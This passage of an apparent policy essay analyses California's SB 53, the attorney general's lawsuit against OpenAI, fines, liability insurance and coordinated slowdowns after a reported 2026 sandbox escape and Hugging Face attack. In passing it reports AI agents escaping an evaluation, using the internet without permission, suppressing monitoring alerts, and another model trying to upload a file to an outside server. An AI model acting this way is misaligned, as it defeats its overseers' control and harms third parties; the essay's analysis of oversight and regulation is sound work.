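California requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face did neither. KQED also reports that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

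SB 53 has a further category for models that deceive their developer to get round its controls, except in evaluations designed to elicit that behaviour. Whether this exclusion applies is more debatable than the lack of injuries. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but the agents then escaped the test itself, so a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. To win, the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

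Even if the argument had succeeded, the result would have been only a confidential report after the attack. A duty to report near misses would have been much more useful. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on about 10 June, a month before the breach. Someone would have had to decide what to tell the state, and the information might have reached the leaders who handled the July break-in.

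Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill and signed SB 53 only after Wiener softened it.

### California turns to older laws

The narrow reporting duty did not protect OpenAI from other laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. The first page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are far older than SB 53.

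Bonta's argument could make voluntary promises enforceable without an AI law. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely told the public it ran dangerous experiments under strict control and constant oversight. If a court agrees, a company's safety promise would count as a claim about its business, much like a carmaker's claim that its cars are safe. The White House accord could then have some legal force too, because a company that publicly promises an independent audit and never gets one may have misled its customers.

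In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major lab has identified. He has a point about incentives, because Bonta used OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including its October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A company that had found the same fault and kept quiet would have given Bonta less evidence to use.

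But OpenAI may not have been very open with the state. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. No court has tested that allegation. Lower penalties for companies that disclose promptly and completely would reward the openness Pusateri described while still punishing a company that hid its records.

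The federal government has moved more slowly. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating AI developers across the industry. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It usually obtains an order first and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The European Commission gained its power to fine developers on 2 August, about three weeks after the breach, and no European penalty for the breach is publicly known.

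### Are the penalties large enough?

In the earlier release example, the company was $20 million better off if it skipped two weeks of testing. A $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation, would leave it $19 million ahead even if it were certain to be caught. If the chance of getting caught were one in four, the fine would have to exceed $80 million to change the decision. New York's $3 million fine for a repeat violation would also be too small.

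The maximum European fine is much larger. It is 3% of annual turnover, or $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, so even a 4% chance of the full fine would outweigh the $20 million. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and a company will give less weight to a penalty that nobody has yet paid.

The possible penalty in California's lawsuit is harder to estimate. The state seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its business, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If each of the 80 alleged incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2020 a California judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay about $344 million over misleading information on pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 275,000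 violations. An appeal court later reduced the total to $302 million. If a court counted each misleading message that reached a Californian, OpenAI's penalty could also be very large.

The other remedies may matter more than the penalty. California wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations, which would take away the gain from cutting corners. It also wants court orders to end the practices. A judge can punish a company for disobeying such an order, so OpenAI's monitoring of its experiments would no longer depend on how much its executives valued it.

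### Making the company pay for the risk

Liability can change a company's incentives without specifying which tests it must run. In the release example, it could make waiting the cheaper choice, but only if victims can prove who caused the harm and the company can pay for it.

Compulsory insurance would help when a company can't pay for the harm it causes. The developer in the earlier example shipped early because it could pay only $500 million of a possible $20 billion harm. Suppose the law makes it liable for $5 billion and requires insurance for that amount. Testing cuts the chance of a claim by 2 percentage points, which saves the insurer an expected $100 million (2% of $5 billion). If the insurer passes on even a third of that as a lower premium, testing costs the developer less than skipping it.

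The insurer has to know whether the company really ran the test, so it has a reason to pay for honest audits. The insurer also needs a way to estimate a risk that has never produced a large claim. Without one, it may charge every developer the same premium, and careful companies would gain nothing. Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide insurers' pending requests to exclude these risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry explicit AI cover.

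Accident insurance for American nuclear plants offers a partial model. Each plant must carry about $500 million of insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must help pay the excess, with a maximum contribution of more than $150 million per reactor. Operators can therefore lose money when a competitor is careless, which gives them a reason to insist on good practice at each other's plants. A similar pool would give AI developers a financial interest in each other's controls, although a handful of companies could not cover the losses from a catastrophe.

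### Slowing down together

Some of what a company loses by waiting goes to its competitors, so a delay costs much less if everyone waits. Suppose $24 million of the $30 million cost in the release example is business lost to a rival. If the rival waits too, each company loses only $6 million by testing and saves $10 million, so both would rather wait together than rush together.

The July petition by AI company staff asked the US government to support an international version of this. Amodei's first *We Must Pace the Frontier* essay, from September, proposed outside evaluators, then coordination between companies, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic could promise only the outside evaluators on its own. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, and OpenAI later proposed industry-wide limits.

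A joint delay is fragile because a company that breaks it can take business from those still waiting. Companies will want proof that their rivals are complying, which embedded evaluators could also provide. Limits on releases are easy to check because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. Limits on training are harder to check, though an evaluator with access to computing records could probably confirm that a large training run had not started. But if a pact covered only releases, companies could continue the race out of sight by using their best unreleased models to speed up their own research.

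### Objections: China, antitrust and capture

A law that makes companies carry out tests they have already promised would usually delay them by days or weeks. Opponents of a slowdown argue that Chinese developers would catch up while American companies waited. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to such a law. OpenAI did not obviously lose its place among the leaders because of its pauses in 2026.

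A longer slowdown would need China's agreement and some way to verify it. Chinese developers may have their own reasons to want safer models. The Vanguard USA reports that the Canadian developer Cohere said in October that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. If Alibaba didn't intend this, China has the same containment problem as the United States, but if it did, an agreement would be harder to trust. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so someone independent should repeat the test.

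Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle to a private pact. Competitors who agree to delay their products may be restricting supply illegally, and good motives are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that the ban protected public safety. The FTC was already investigating the same companies in September, so their lawyers had good reason to be cautious.

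The companies have options that carry less antitrust risk. They can jointly ask the government for a law, which is generally protected, and then obey it. They can share information about dangerous behaviour and testing methods without agreeing on release dates. Congress could also exempt a narrowly written safety agreement from antitrust law and have a regulator supervise it, which would make it harder for the companies to use the agreement to keep prices high.

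Supervision would do little good if the companies controlled the supervisor. Leading developers have the money and expertise to shape rules in their favor, and rules with high fixed costs hurt smaller competitors most. Homewood and colleagues concede that compliance reviews may be too expensive for small AI companies. SB 53 partly addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies above its revenue threshold.

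Governments can also become financially dependent on the companies they regulate. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, which is some evidence against regulatory capture. The state's independence will be tested further if it wins and has to decide whether to seek an order that would slow the company down.
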